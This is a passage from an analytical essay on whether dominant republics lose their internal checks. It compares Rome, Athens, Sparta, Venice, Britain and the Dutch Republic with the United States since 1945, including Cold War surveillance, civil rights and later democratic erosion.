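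After refusing to compromise, the elite had few lawful ways to deal with the conflicts that followed. Rome had no police force, and citizens could appeal to the people against an official who used force on them. In 121 BC, when Gaius Gracchus's supporters occupied the Aventine hill, the Senate passed a decree urging the consul Opimius to protect the state. Opimius killed large numbers of them. The decree did not make this legal, but it gave him political cover, and a court acquitted him the following year. The Senate used the same kind of decree against Caesar in January 49 BC, and no foreign danger prompted either decree.

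Santangelo, in *The Crisis of the Roman Republic*, reports the historian Gregory Golden's view that the Romans had plenty of time to solve their problems but no arbitrator whom every side considered fair. The Senate might have been that arbitrator before its members killed Tiberius Gracchus. Edward Watts puts even more weight on domestic choices. In *Mortal Republic*, which he discussed with Smithsonian Magazine, he argues that the Romans let their republic die by failing to protect its institutions. This may be too hard on ordinary citizens, most of whom never got to vote on whether Sulla or Caesar should march on Rome.

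### Accident and the end of the civil wars

Even the last civil war was avoidable. On 1 December 50 BC, the Senate voted by 370 to 22 that Caesar and Pompey should both give up their commands. The consul Marcellus ignored the vote and asked Pompey to defend the state, and Caesar invaded a few weeks later. Each man had gained an army through his provinces, but a small minority of senators and two proud generals started the war.

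The Republic's fate was still open after Caesar's victory. Senators murdered him in 44 BC, and for a time the Senate had both consuls and most of the army in Italy on its side against Caesar's lieutenant Mark Antony. In April 43 BC, the consuls beat Antony near Mutina in northern Italy, but one died in the fighting and the other of his wounds. That left Octavian, who was nineteen, as the strongest commander there. He marched on Rome that summer and made himself consul. If either consul had survived, Octavian might have remained a junior ally of the Senate. *How republics die* describes so many other causes particular to Rome that the case is hard to fit into any general theory.

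Supremacy did remove one danger of civil war. The Romans fought one another on and off for almost two decades after 49 BC, and no foreign power was strong enough to conquer them. The Parthians came closest when they overran Syria in 40 BC with the help of Quintus Labienus, a Roman who had sided with Caesar's assassins, but Roman troops soon drove them out. Sallust's theory is most convincing on this point. A strong Carthage might have made such long wars suicidal, although the Romans had already begun fighting each other in the 80s BC while Mithridates held Asia.

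Octavian defeated Antony, his last rival, in 31 BC and lived for another 44 years, which gave the Romans time to get used to monarchy. A serious illness almost killed him in 23 BC, before he had an obvious successor, and his death then might have reopened the contest for power. He also provided for discharged soldiers, which the Senate had failed to do. In AD 6 he set up a military treasury to pay their discharge bonuses, funded partly by an inheritance tax that the senators hated. The Republic could have funded something similar, but the senators would have had to tax themselves.

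## Athens and other dominant republics

The Athenians could pay the men who fought for them more easily than the Romans could. For much of the fifth century BC, other Greek cities funded the Athenian fleet, and over the same decades the poorer citizens who rowed its ships gained power at home.

### Empire abroad, wider democracy at home

In 478 BC, after the Greeks beat back a Persian invasion, Athens took command of a league of cities that planned to keep fighting Persia at sea. Some members contributed ships and crews, and others paid money. Within about twelve years the league had destroyed a large Persian fleet at the Eurymedon river, in what is now southern Turkey. The Athenians kept the league going anyway and used force against members that tried to leave. Most members came to prefer paying tribute over manning warships, which left Athens with almost the only navy in the Aegean.

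The Persian invasion had at first helped the aristocrats. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, by Aristotle or one of his pupils, says that in 480 BC the generals despaired and told everyone to look after himself. The Areopagus, a council of former magistrates, got the crews aboard by giving each man eight drachmas. The prestige it won this way let it dominate the city for about seventeen years. In 462/1 BC, Ephialtes took away most of its powers and divided them among the Council of Five Hundred, the Assembly and the courts.

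This order of events fits Hamilton's argument, since severe danger strengthened a small body of men, who lost their power soon after the danger eased. Scheidel (2005), in *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, stresses instead that Athens fought more after the reform than before, with expeditions to Cyprus, Egypt and Phoenicia in the 450s. He thinks that giving ordinary citizens more power allowed Athens to ask more of them in war. The dates fit both explanations. Aristotle's account of the plot against the Areopagus is little help in choosing between them, because it gives a leading part to Themistocles, who was probably already in exile.

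A later reform opened the archonships, the city's oldest magistracies, to men of the third property class, many of them farmers, from 457 BC. Pericles then introduced pay for jurors. Aristotle says he did it to compete with Cimon, a rich general who fed his neighbours and let anyone take fruit from his orchards. Whatever his motive, the public wage made jurors less dependent on patrons like Cimon.

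While Athenian citizens gained more power over their leaders, they also made citizenship harder to get. In 451/0 BC the Assembly passed Pericles' proposal to limit citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. Aristotle says it did this because there were now so many citizens, and the citizens may also have wanted to share the profits of empire among fewer people. Carugati and Ober estimate that Athens had up to 50,000 citizens in this period, out of a total population of about 350,000.

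### Who gained from the empire

In an essay reprinted in Low's *The Athenian Empire*, the historian Moses Finley drew up a "balance sheet" of the empire's costs and benefits. He trusted only one figure for the money it brought in, the 600 talents a year that Thucydides gives for the start of the war with Sparta in 431 BC. Xenophon put the city's total revenue at 1,000 talents, so about three-fifths came from abroad.

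A warship's crew of 200 cost one talent a month at a drachma a day per man. Plutarch says sixty ships cruised for eight months every year. If so, their crews would have cost 480 talents a year, or 240 at the half-drachma rate of earlier decades. At either rate, the empire could pay for the fleet in an ordinary year and have money left for jurors and temples.

Finley also counted up to 10,000 Athenians, most of them poor, who received land or rents confiscated from other cities. He concluded that the empire directly benefited the poorer half of the citizens to an extent unknown in the Roman empire or in modern ones. Rich Athenians gained too, though he found it harder to say how. Some acquired estates abroad. Oionias held land on the island of Euboea that sold for more than 81 talents after he was convicted of sacrilege. That is four times the value of the largest known estate in Attica, although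 the figure of 81 talents may be a mistake in the inscription. More generally, tribute paid for a navy that rich taxpayers would otherwise have had to fund.

Finley thought the empire gave Athens both the money and the political motive to pay citizens for holding office, which no other Greek city is known to have done regularly. The historian A. H. M. Jones had objected that the payments continued after Athens lost its empire. Finley replied that institutions often outlast the conditions that produced them, and gave trial by jury as an example. His reply is fair for jury pay but weaker for Assembly pay, which the Athenians introduced only after 403 BC, when the empire had gone, and soon raised from one obol to three. The empire may well have been necessary to start the practice, but Athens could extend it without an empire.

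### Whether rowing made the poor powerful

An anonymous Athenian critic of democracy, sometimes called the Old Oligarch, wrote that the men who rowed the ships also held power in the state. Rowers could refuse to serve, and no Athenian leader could hold the empire without them.

Scheidel shows that navies did not always have this effect. The island of Aegina seems to have been an oligarchy, even though it had up to 70 warships, which would have needed about 14,000 men. Corinth sent 40 ships to fight Persia and was probably an oligarchy too. Slaves and hired foreigners may have rowed some of these ships, which would have given citizens less leverage than the size of the fleets suggests. Scheidel also looked at twenty city-state cultures, from Sumer to Switzerland, for which he had evidence of how they raised soldiers. Sixteen probably relied on large numbers of ordinary men at some point,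 and nearly half of those were monarchies.

He still thinks the Athenian pattern is too consistent to dismiss, because military service and political rights expanded together for about 150 years. The difference may be that poor Athenians were already organised politically, through the Assembly, before the city built its great fleet. The fleet then made their votes harder to ignore.

The fleet also differed from the overseas Roman legions in Montesquieu's argument, because most Athenian campaigns were short and crews usually came home to the harbour of the city where they voted. The Assembly elected ten generals every year and could try them at any time. In 406 BC it condemned the generals who had just won the battle of Arginusae, because they had failed to rescue survivors from the water. The Assembly judged them together without a proper trial, which was unjust and illegal, but the case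 also shows how little chance an Athenian general had of turning his men against the city.

### Two coups and a recovery

The democracy fell for the first time after the Athenians lost most of their navy and a large army in Sicily in 413 BC. According to Carugati and Ober, rich citizens feared that the Assembly would take their property to continue the war, and nothing in the constitution could stop it. Conspirators murdered leading democrats. In 411 BC they held an Assembly meeting outside the city, at which wealthier men were overrepresented, and the Assembly handed power to a council of four hundred. Aristotle says many voters accepted this because they believed the king of Persia would more readily ally with an oligarchy. The new rulers abolished most pay for office, as well as the prosecutions that protected the constitution from illegal proposals.

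The coup is strong evidence against Sallust's idea that a dangerous enemy restrains ambition. A Spartan garrison held a fort less than a day's march away, yet the oligarchs attacked the democracy during the city's worst danger since the Persian invasion. The coup doesn't fit Montesquieu's theory either, because no general marched home with a loyal army. The crews of the fleet at Samos opposed the coup, set up their own democratic government, and kept fighting Sparta. The Four Hundred had lost the force that Athens most needed, and they fell after about four months, when a naval defeat led to the loss of Euboea. A more moderate oligarchy followed, and the citizens restored full democracy in 410 BC.

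The thirty aristocrats who took power after Athens surrendered in 404 BC asked for a Spartan garrison and, by Aristotle's count, killed at least 1,500 people. Exiles defeated them within a year. The restored democracy passed an amnesty and then addressed the Assembly's inability to keep its promises. It separated permanent laws from decrees on particular matters and barred decrees from contradicting laws. New laws required a separate procedure, which only the Assembly could start but which it did not wholly control. Athens therefore strengthened its checks on the Assembly just after losing its empire.

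The Athenians kept these reforms until Macedon ended the democracy in 322 BC. Athens led a new naval league from 378/7 BC. The Athenian fleet grew from 100 ships in 377 BC to 283 in 357, but Scheidel points out that the rich now paid heavy taxes to support it. The democracy survived the revolt of several allies in the 350s and defeat by Macedon in 338 BC. Lane writes that the Macedonians later installed the philosopher Demetrius of Phalerum, who governed the city from 317 to 307 BC.

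*Facing staseis in democratic Athens*, an essay on civil strife, compares fifth-century Athens with the less stable democracies of Sicily. It argues that democratic reform had brought Athenian citizens closer together, but also links both coups to that reform. The closer ties would help explain why democracy returned so quickly, and this explanation does not depend on the empire.

Athens is still an imperfect test of supremacy. Sparta could invade its territory by land throughout the fifth century, and eventually beat it at sea with Persian money. Athenian leaders always needed rowers and had an enemy to fear, so the city shows what an empire and its revenues can do while a rival survives, but not what would have happened to poor citizens' rights if Sparta had collapsed around 450 BC and Athens had needed only a few dozen patrol ships. *Ancient Mediterranean City-State Empires*, which compares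 Athens, Carthage and Rome, finds that the Athenian and Carthaginian empires broke under foreign pressure, while Rome's lasted much longer by becoming a monarchy. Athens may have kept its democracy partly because it lost its empire before it had to choose between the two.

### Sparta after 404 BC

Victory made Sparta the strongest state in Greece, and it had unusually old checks on its leaders. Two kings from separate families reigned together, alongside a council of elders. Each year citizens elected five officials called ephors, who could put a king on trial. No one could command the fleet twice. When the Spartans wanted Lysander back in 405 BC, they got around this rule by making him deputy to an admiral who had little real authority.

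Lysander won the war, sent home a great deal of silver and put his friends in control of many cities that Athens had ruled. He was the kind of commander Montesquieu worried about, but Sparta's institutions contained him. King Pausanias undercut him in 403 BC by making peace between the Athenian factions instead of crushing the democrats, and the ephors soon stopped supporting the governments Lysander had set up. Pausanias himself faced trial when he came home, and the judges only narrowly acquitted him. Sparta kept its kings and ephors long after its defeat by Thebes at Leuctra in 371 BC ended its dominance. King Cleomenes III abolished the ephors in 227 BC, when Sparta was a minor power trying to recover its old position.

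The number of people these checks served fell. Herodotus gives Sparta about 8,000 citizen soldiers in 480 BC, and by 371 it probably had fewer than 1,500. Fewer people owned the land, and a man who could not contribute his share to the common meals lost his full rights. Around 399 BC Cinadon, who was not a full citizen, plotted an uprising. Xenophon reports that Cinadon took a possible recruit to the marketplace and had him count the full citizens. There were about forty besides the officials, among some 4,000 other people. The ephors executed the plotters without consulting the assembly.

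Foreign wealth may have made this inequality worse, as fourth-century critics complained. But the number of citizens had been falling for decades before Sparta beat Athens, so Sparta's supremacy cannot have started the decline. That supremacy also lasted only 33 years, which is a short time to judge its effects on institutions already several centuries old.

### Venice closes its council

Venice grew rich from trade without dominating its rivals. Puga and Trefler argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that long-distance trade first spread political power more widely there and then concentrated it. Many merchants grew rich and wanted limits on the doge, the city's ruler for life. In 1032 they ended a practice that had made the office almost hereditary, and in 1172 they created the assembly that became the Great Council. Poor men could trade too, through a contract called the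 *colleganza*, in which an investor at home put up the money and a travelling merchant did the trading for a share of the profit.

From 1297 to 1323, Venice's richest families changed the rules so that only members of certain families could sit in the Council. Puga and Trefler collected the names of 8,178 men elected to it between 1261 and 1296 and found that newcomers had been taking seats from the most powerful families. They argue that these families let in some of the newly rich to avoid a revolt, then used the enlarged Council to keep everyone else out of the best trade. Surviving contracts show that use of the *colleganza* narrowed to the nobles, and then to the most powerful of them. The families that had dominated the Council before 1297 later controlled the state's merchant galleys, and records of 6,959 noble marriages show that they were also the best connected.

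The study explains well why the same trade could have opposite political effects. While many merchants shared the profits, they had reason to support limits on the ruler. When a few families had much more than the rest, they could use those limits to protect themselves. The study largely leaves another possible cause, rivalry between clans, to other historians. The closure may also have been a way to stop noble families from fighting over seats.

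Genoa threatened Venice throughout this period. Its fleet defeated the Venetians off Curzola in 1298, the year after the closure began, and in 1379 Genoese forces took Chioggia, at the edge of the Venetian lagoon. So having a strong rival did not stop the rich from shutting others out. But the bargain over military service had a small success in 1381, when the war ended and Venice admitted thirty new families to the nobility as a reward for their help in it.

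The closure did not produce one-man rule either. Political participation shrank, but the nobles continued to check the doge and each other. When Doge Marin Falier plotted to make himself prince in 1355, the Venetians beheaded him. The republic lasted until Napoleon ended it in 1797.

### Britain after 1815

Britain dominated the seas after its wars with Napoleon, and it soon had the world's leading industrial economy. It was much weaker on land than Russia or Austria, and fears of a French invasion returned several times in the middle of the nineteenth century. Still, no rival could easily threaten its survival.

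For the first few years the government became more repressive. In August 1819 cavalry rode into a large crowd demanding reform in Manchester and killed at least fifteen people. Ministers feared revolution rather than invasion, as they had in 1817, and Parliament responded with the Six Acts, which restricted public meetings, banned private military drilling, taxed cheap political papers and made it easier to punish radical writers.

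But several of the restrictions lapsed within a few years, and Parliament gradually extended the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 gave it to about one man in five in England and Wales. The act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate, and after the act of 1884 about six men in ten could vote. Women still could not vote, and until 1911 the House of Lords could block any bill.

Naval supremacy probably did not cause these reforms. In 1831 crowds rioted in Bristol and Nottingham after the Lords rejected a reform bill, and the Lords gave way in 1832 only when the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them if necessary. In 1867 a Conservative government extended the vote partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Norway and Belgium adopted fairly liberal constitutions in these years without dominating anyone. It is more plausible that safety removed an obstacle to reform, since in the 1790s ministers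 had prosecuted reformers as dangerous sympathisers with France.

Britain also fits poorly with the idea that rulers grant rights mainly because they need soldiers. Parliament passed all three acts when Britain had a volunteer army and was not preparing for a mass war. The idea better explains 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women after more than three years of total war.

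### The cases side by side

| Case | Degree of dominance | Change in checks | Delay | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 478–404 BC | Partial. It ruled the Aegean, but Sparta and Persia stayed dangerous. | Citizens gained power, with two short oligarchies after defeats. | 16 years to Ephialtes' reforms | Need for rowers, and public revenue from abroad |
| Sparta, 404–371 BC | Strong within Greece, but brief. | Offices kept their powers while the citizen body shrank. | Shrinkage began before dominance | Rival offices restrained commanders; land passed into fewer hands |
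| Rome, 146–27 BC | Close to complete around the Mediterranean. | Voters gained the secret ballot, but civil wars ended in monarchy. | 13 years to the first killings, 58 to Sulla's march, 119 to Augustus | Armies dependent on generals, and refusal to reform |
| Venice, from 1297 | Rich but not dominant. Genoa was a serious rival. | Fewer families could take part; checks on the doge held. | No date of dominance to count from | Trading wealth in few hands |
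| Britain, 1815–84 | Supreme at sea, but not on land. | Brief repression, then a much wider vote. | 4 years to the Six Acts, 17 to the first Reform Act | Organised pressure and party competition, in conditions of safety |
| United States, since 1945 | Large, especially after 1991, but with nuclear-armed rivals. | Disputed. Elections continued while presidential power grew. | Presidential power grew well before 1991 | Emergency powers and secrecy |

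The delays are hard to compare because they depend on which event counts as the first important change. For Rome, the delay could be 13 years or 119. The number of years observed also matters. Someone judging Rome in 96 BC, fifty years after the fall of Carthage, would have seen political killings and street violence, but Rome still held annual elections, had recently completed a set of secret-ballot laws, and had never had one of its own armies march on the city.

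### How little so few cases can establish

Suppose every dominant republic has the same unknown chance of lasting democratic erosion, and that before we look at any cases, every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely (a uniform prior). If *k* out of *n* republics eroded, the best estimate of the chance is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession.

Venice was not dominant, so excluding it leaves five republics. If only Rome eroded, the estimated chance of erosion is (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29 per cent. There is a 95 per cent probability that the true chance lies between 4 and 64 per cent, so erosion could be rare or more likely than not.

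| Classification | Erosions | Estimated chance | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Rome eroded | 1 of 5 | 29% | 4–64% |
| Rome and either Sparta or the United States | 2 of 5 | 43% | 12–78% |
| Rome, Sparta and the United States | 3 of 5 | 57% | 22–88% |
| Rome is the only case that counts as dominant | 1 of 1 | 67% | 16–99% |

Changing the verdict on one republic, such as Sparta, moves the estimate by 14 percentage points. A historian who judges Sparta by its number of citizens will say that it eroded, while one who judges it by the powers of its kings and ephors will say that it did not. More cases would narrow the interval considerably. With 20 erosions in 100 republics, it would be about 13 to 29 per cent.

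The calculation is also too generous. It treats the cases as independent and similar, but the British and the founders of the United States had read about Rome and tried to avoid its fate. It also gives Britain's 69 years the same weight as Rome's 119, although a longer period gives a republic more time to fail.

The larger problem is that the estimate can't show whether dominance has any effect without a matching figure for republics that were not dominant. If 40 per cent of comparable but weaker republics lost their checks over a similar period, an estimate of 29 per cent for dominant ones would be some evidence that dominance protects them. Scheidel cites a survey by the historian Hans-Joachim Gehrke of 283 episodes of civil strife in Greek cities during the fifth and fourth centuries BC. In up to 63 of them a democracy became an oligarchy, and in up to 70 the reverse happened. Outside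 powers took part in 204. Ordinary Greek democracies therefore fell quite often, but Gehrke's figures can't provide the comparison because they count episodes of strife and leave out the years without any.

### Famous republics are a poor sample

People study Rome partly because it fell so dramatically. A republic that beat its rivals and then held uneventful elections for two centuries would attract fewer historians, so judging by famous cases probably overstates the danger. Suppose twenty republics became dominant and four of them eroded. If historians wrote about three of those four but only four of the other sixteen, readers would see erosion in three of seven cases, or 43 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent.

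Relying on famous states can also hide failures, because historians can identify the constitutions of only about 200 of the more than 1,000 Greek city-states, mostly the larger or luckier ones. Which cases count as failures also depends on definitions. The publisher's description of *How republics die* calls Rome the only place where long-established popular rule collapsed from internal causes. Athens in 411 BC comes close to being another, since it had been a democracy for almost a century and Athenians carried out the coup themselves, although only a military disaster gave them the chance.

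A fairer sample would start with a list of every republic that became dominant, drawn up by someone who did not know what happened to each one afterwards. It would probably include the Dutch Republic, which was the leading sea power in the 1650s. After the republic made peace with Spain in 1648, most of its provinces left the office of stadtholder, a post close to that of a monarch, vacant for more than twenty years. When France invaded in 1672, the frightened Dutch made William of Orange stadtholder, and a mob in The Hague murdered Johan de Witt, who had led the republic while the office was vacant. The Dutch case supports Hamilton's view more than Sallust's. Adding it as a sixth dominant republic, and counting it as one that did not erode, would lower the first estimate from 29 to 25 per cent.

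## What American supremacy did to American checks

The effects of supremacy are easier to study in the United States than in Britain or the Dutch Republic, because American power has changed several times while the constitution has stayed largely the same. The United States held a nuclear monopoly until 1949, faced the Soviet Union in the Cold War until 1991, and then had no equal until China grew into a serious rival. If losing a rival weakens internal checks, the damage should have begun after 1991, but if danger weakens them, it should have been worst during the Cold War.

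### The nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and around fifty a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on seventy Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

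The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians dispute how much. It also let the United States bring most of its soldiers home while still offering western Europe some protection. It did not stop the Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. President Truman answered the blockade with an airlift. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The American monopoly also did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected.

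The atomic bomb led to new government controls at home. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the production of bomb fuel a government monopoly. It also made almost all information about designing bombs and producing their fuel secret from the moment anyone came up with it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

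Congress did set some limits. Scientists campaigned against an early bill that would have given military officers a large role, and the final act put a commission of five civilians in charge, subject to Senate approval. It also created a joint committee of eighteen members of Congress, whom the commission had to keep fully informed. But the act contained no rule on who could order a nuclear attack, and in practice the president alone made that decision. Civilians therefore kept control over the military, but Congress had no say in the use of nuclear weapons.

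The secrecy also hid the atomic bomb project more effectively from Americans than from Stalin. By June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb, while most members of Congress did not know that the project existed.

The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and a single military establishment under a civilian secretary. Some members of Congress feared an American secret police, so the act denied the CIA police powers and any role in internal security. But it let the council give the agency other duties related to intelligence. Officials used this vague clause to justify secret operations abroad, beginning with money for the Christian Democrats in Italy's 1948 election. A 1949 act let the agency spend money without the usual public accounts.

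Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in March 1947, nine days after he asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. By a common estimate, some 2,700 people lost their jobs over the next nine years and 12,000 resigned. Even with a monopoly on atomic weapons, Americans had not felt safe enough to do without such a programme. But in the same month Congress reacted to Franklin Roosevelt's four election victories by proposing the Twenty-second Amendment, which limits presidents to two elected terms. The states ratified it in 1951, and it is still one of the strongest checks on any president.

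Most of these changes were made out of fear of the Soviet Union, as Hamilton would have predicted. But Congress wanted the secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act partly to preserve an American lead. A dominant state can therefore have reasons for secrecy that don't depend on how strong its rivals already are.

### Losses during the Cold War

Schlesinger's complaint about presidential war powers is strongest for Korea and Vietnam. Truman sent troops to Korea in June 1950 without asking Congress to declare war. In August 1964 Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Only two senators and no House members voted against it. The two undeclared wars killed nearly 95,000 Americans.

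Domestic spying did more direct damage to political opposition. The FBI's COINTELPRO programme, which ran from 1956 to 1971, began with the Communist Party and spread to civil rights groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents planted false stories, broke up marriages and tried to get people fired. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. From 1953 to 1973 the CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States. It also compiled files on about 7,200 American citizens in an operation against the anti-war movement, although the 1947 act had denied it any role in internal security.

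Courts did little to stop the early repression. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for Communist Party leaders who had taught and advocated revolution but had not attempted one. In 1957, after the Korean War had ended and the Senate had censured Joseph McCarthy, the Court narrowed the law so much that most such prosecutions became impractical.

This evidence supports the view that danger harms checks more than it supports the view that a republic needs a rival. Yet several of the targets posed no foreign danger. Neither King nor most opponents of the war were working for the Soviet Union. Officials gained secret tools because of fear of a foreign enemy, then used them on people they disliked for other reasons.

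### Corrections by courts and Congress

The clearest early defeat for a president came during the Korean War. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. Within two months, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so without Congress. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks. The judges were willing to check a president in wartime, although the case concerned steel mills at home rather than the conduct of the war.

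Most of the other corrections came in the 1970s. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and in 1972 it required warrants for wiretaps on domestic radicals. In 1973 Congress overrode President Nixon's veto to pass the War Powers Resolution. It requires a president to report within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days (90 in some cases) unless Congress authorizes the operation. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limited a president's ability to refuse to spend money that Congress had approved.

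In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and published much of what is now known about their abuses. Its work led to permanent intelligence committees in both houses and, in 1978, to a special court that must approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents inside the country.

These reforms have held up unevenly. The ban on refusing to spend money worked reasonably well for decades. The special court had turned down only 11 of almost 34,000 applications by the end of 2012, though it made the government change others. Presidents have generally reported to Congress under the War Powers Resolution without accepting that it binds them. In 2011 President Obama's lawyers argued that bombing Libya for more than sixty days did not count as hostilities.

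The corrections came when relations with the Soviet Union had improved, the war in Vietnam had gone badly, and Watergate had discredited Nixon. Greater physical safety does not explain them, because the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons in 1975 than in 1950. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress under a Republican president, which gave many members a political reason to investigate. The Church Committee nevertheless also exposed abuses under Kennedy and Johnson.

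### How Soviet competition helped civil rights

While presidents gained more freedom from Congress, many more Americans gained political rights. In Mississippi, about 7 per cent of Black adults were registered to vote in 1964, and about 60 per cent by 1967, two years after the Voting Rights Act. This was the largest expansion of American democracy in the twentieth century after women won the vote, and it came at the height of the country's rivalry with the Soviet Union.

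The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that civil rights reform was partly a result of the rivalry with the Soviet Union. American diplomats kept reporting that news of lynchings and segregation was harming the country's reputation, especially in Asia and Africa, and that the Soviets were exploiting it in their propaganda. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in the school segregation cases that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The department included a statement from the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, on the damage to foreign relations. When the Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the government's radio station, Voice of America, quickly broadcast the news in 34 languages.

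Other evidence concerns smaller decisions. In 1958 people around the world protested the death sentence an Alabama court had given Jimmy Wilson, a Black man convicted of stealing less than two dollars. The secretary of state told the governor about the protests, and the governor commuted the sentence. Restaurants on the main road between New York and Washington refused to serve African diplomats, so the Kennedy administration lobbied Maryland to outlaw such discrimination, and the state did so in 1963.

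Dudziak also describes how the Cold War held reform back. The State Department cancelled the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950 because he criticised American racism while abroad. Segregationists called civil rights activists communists, and officials sometimes cared more about the country's image than about the people suffering discrimination. A famous court ruling could improve that image abroad even though most southern schools remained segregated for another decade.

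Her evidence shows that federal officials cared about foreign opinion and used it to argue for reform. It is much harder to show that the reforms would have failed without the Soviet Union, because millions of Black Americans had moved to northern states where they could vote, and the two major civil rights acts followed years of boycotts, lawsuits and marches. Soviet pressure probably made presidents act sooner and more firmly.

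The Soviet Union helped civil rights in the United States because both powers wanted the support of newly independent countries, and because the Soviets could truthfully accuse the United States of betraying its own principles. It did not help by frightening Americans into unity, so this reason for wanting a rival differs from the ones that Sallust and Plutarch's Nasica gave. A rival that offered no alternative model would not have had this effect, nor would any rival in a world without countries worth persuading.

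Military service also helped extend the vote, as it had before. In 1971 the Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. Its supporters argued that men old enough to be drafted for Vietnam were old enough to vote, and the states ratified it in about a hundred days.

### Samuels on the loss of the Soviet rival

In the decade after 1991, the United States behaved much as Hamilton would have hoped. Defence spending fell from about 5 per cent of national output in 1990 to about 3 per cent in 2000, and the number of active troops from about 2 million to 1.4 million. Congress ordered the release of records on Kennedy's assassination. But the Cold War agencies survived, including the CIA, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan unsuccessfully proposed abolishing in 1991.

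In *The International Context of Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist David Samuels argues that the Soviet Union's collapse had a hidden drawback, because competition with the Soviets had given both American parties a reason to promote democracy abroad. He accepts Dudziak's view that the same competition had earlier given them a reason to support civil rights. President Clinton joked in 1993 that he missed the Cold War, and Samuels thinks he meant that promoting democracy was harder to justify without an ideological enemy.

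In his account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 then made things worse. Both parties accepted more surveillance and more heavily armed police in the name of security, and the war on terror increased hostility towards immigrants. Republicans had also been gaining support from voters who resented the civil rights reforms. Democrats still had reason to defend minority rights because they needed minority voters, but Republicans had less, and no foreign rival pushed either party to do so.

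Samuels denies that Russia or China has taken the Soviet Union's place. He thinks Russian kleptocracy is less obviously opposed to American democracy than Soviet communism was. American officials describe China mainly as an economic or military threat, and its rise has not caused the dread of the early Cold War. He also finds that support for democracy has weakened in the European Union and the Vatican since the Cold War, so he thinks the important change is the loss of a shared enemy, not American supremacy in particular.

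Samuels's argument explains why a republic might lose some of its reasons to improve when a rival collapses. It is less convincing as an explanation of the damage to American checks. Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act in 2006, fifteen years after the Soviet collapse, with a Senate vote of 98 to 0. The Supreme Court, whose members don't need to win elections, disabled one of the act's main provisions in 2013. Samuels is also mostly explaining why American politicians stopped standing up for democracy abroad, and he acknowledges that nobody can measure these international effects precisely.

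The American response to the attacks of 2001 counts against the simple claim that enemies are good for republics. The terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people but could not have conquered the United States or destroyed its government. Congress still authorised force against those responsible, with only one member voting no, and presidents of both parties later used that authority against groups that had not existed in 2001. Samuels can answer that terrorists, unlike the Soviet Union, did not compete with the United States to look more just. But that answer implies that a republic needs a very particular kind of rival, which is a much narrower claim than Sallust's.

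His account also implies that the Cold War was partly responsible for the later trouble. If rivalry with the Soviet Union helped bring about the civil rights acts, and the acts drove many white southerners into the Republican Party, then the rivalry helped divide the parties as well as unite them.

### Parties, inequality, media and race

Domestic causes could explain democratic erosion in the United States without any change in its foreign rivals. The one that bears most directly on checks is party sorting, in which conservatives gathered in one party and liberals in the other. In the 1960s both parties contained many of each, so a president regularly faced opponents in his own party. In 2006 the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that Congress had come to check presidents mainly when the other party controlled it. Sorting was under way by the late 1960s and continued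 through the last decades of the Cold War, so the Soviet collapse cannot have started it.

The sorting of voters into parties was closely connected to race. After the Democrats passed the civil rights acts with the help of many northern Republicans, white southerners gradually moved to the Republican Party. Disputes about race, immigration and national identity came to divide the parties from each other rather than internally. This gave each side more reason to fear losing an election, and voters who fear the other party may excuse illegal acts by a president from their own.

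Inequality also began to rise around 1980, well before the Cold War ended. In a 2025 paper comparing many countries, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion. Their finding does not show how much inequality contributed to erosion in the United States. Barack Obama won two elections when inequality was very high, and democracy did not erode nearly as much during his presidency as it did in 2025.

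Changes in the media are harder to separate from the end of the Cold War because the two happened at about the same time. In 1987 the government stopped requiring broadcasters to cover controversial issues fairly, and Fox News began in 1996. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable carried Fox News by 2000 with towns where it did not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This effect is small, though it was enough to matter in the very close election of 2000, and it concerns votes for a party rather than willingness to break rules.

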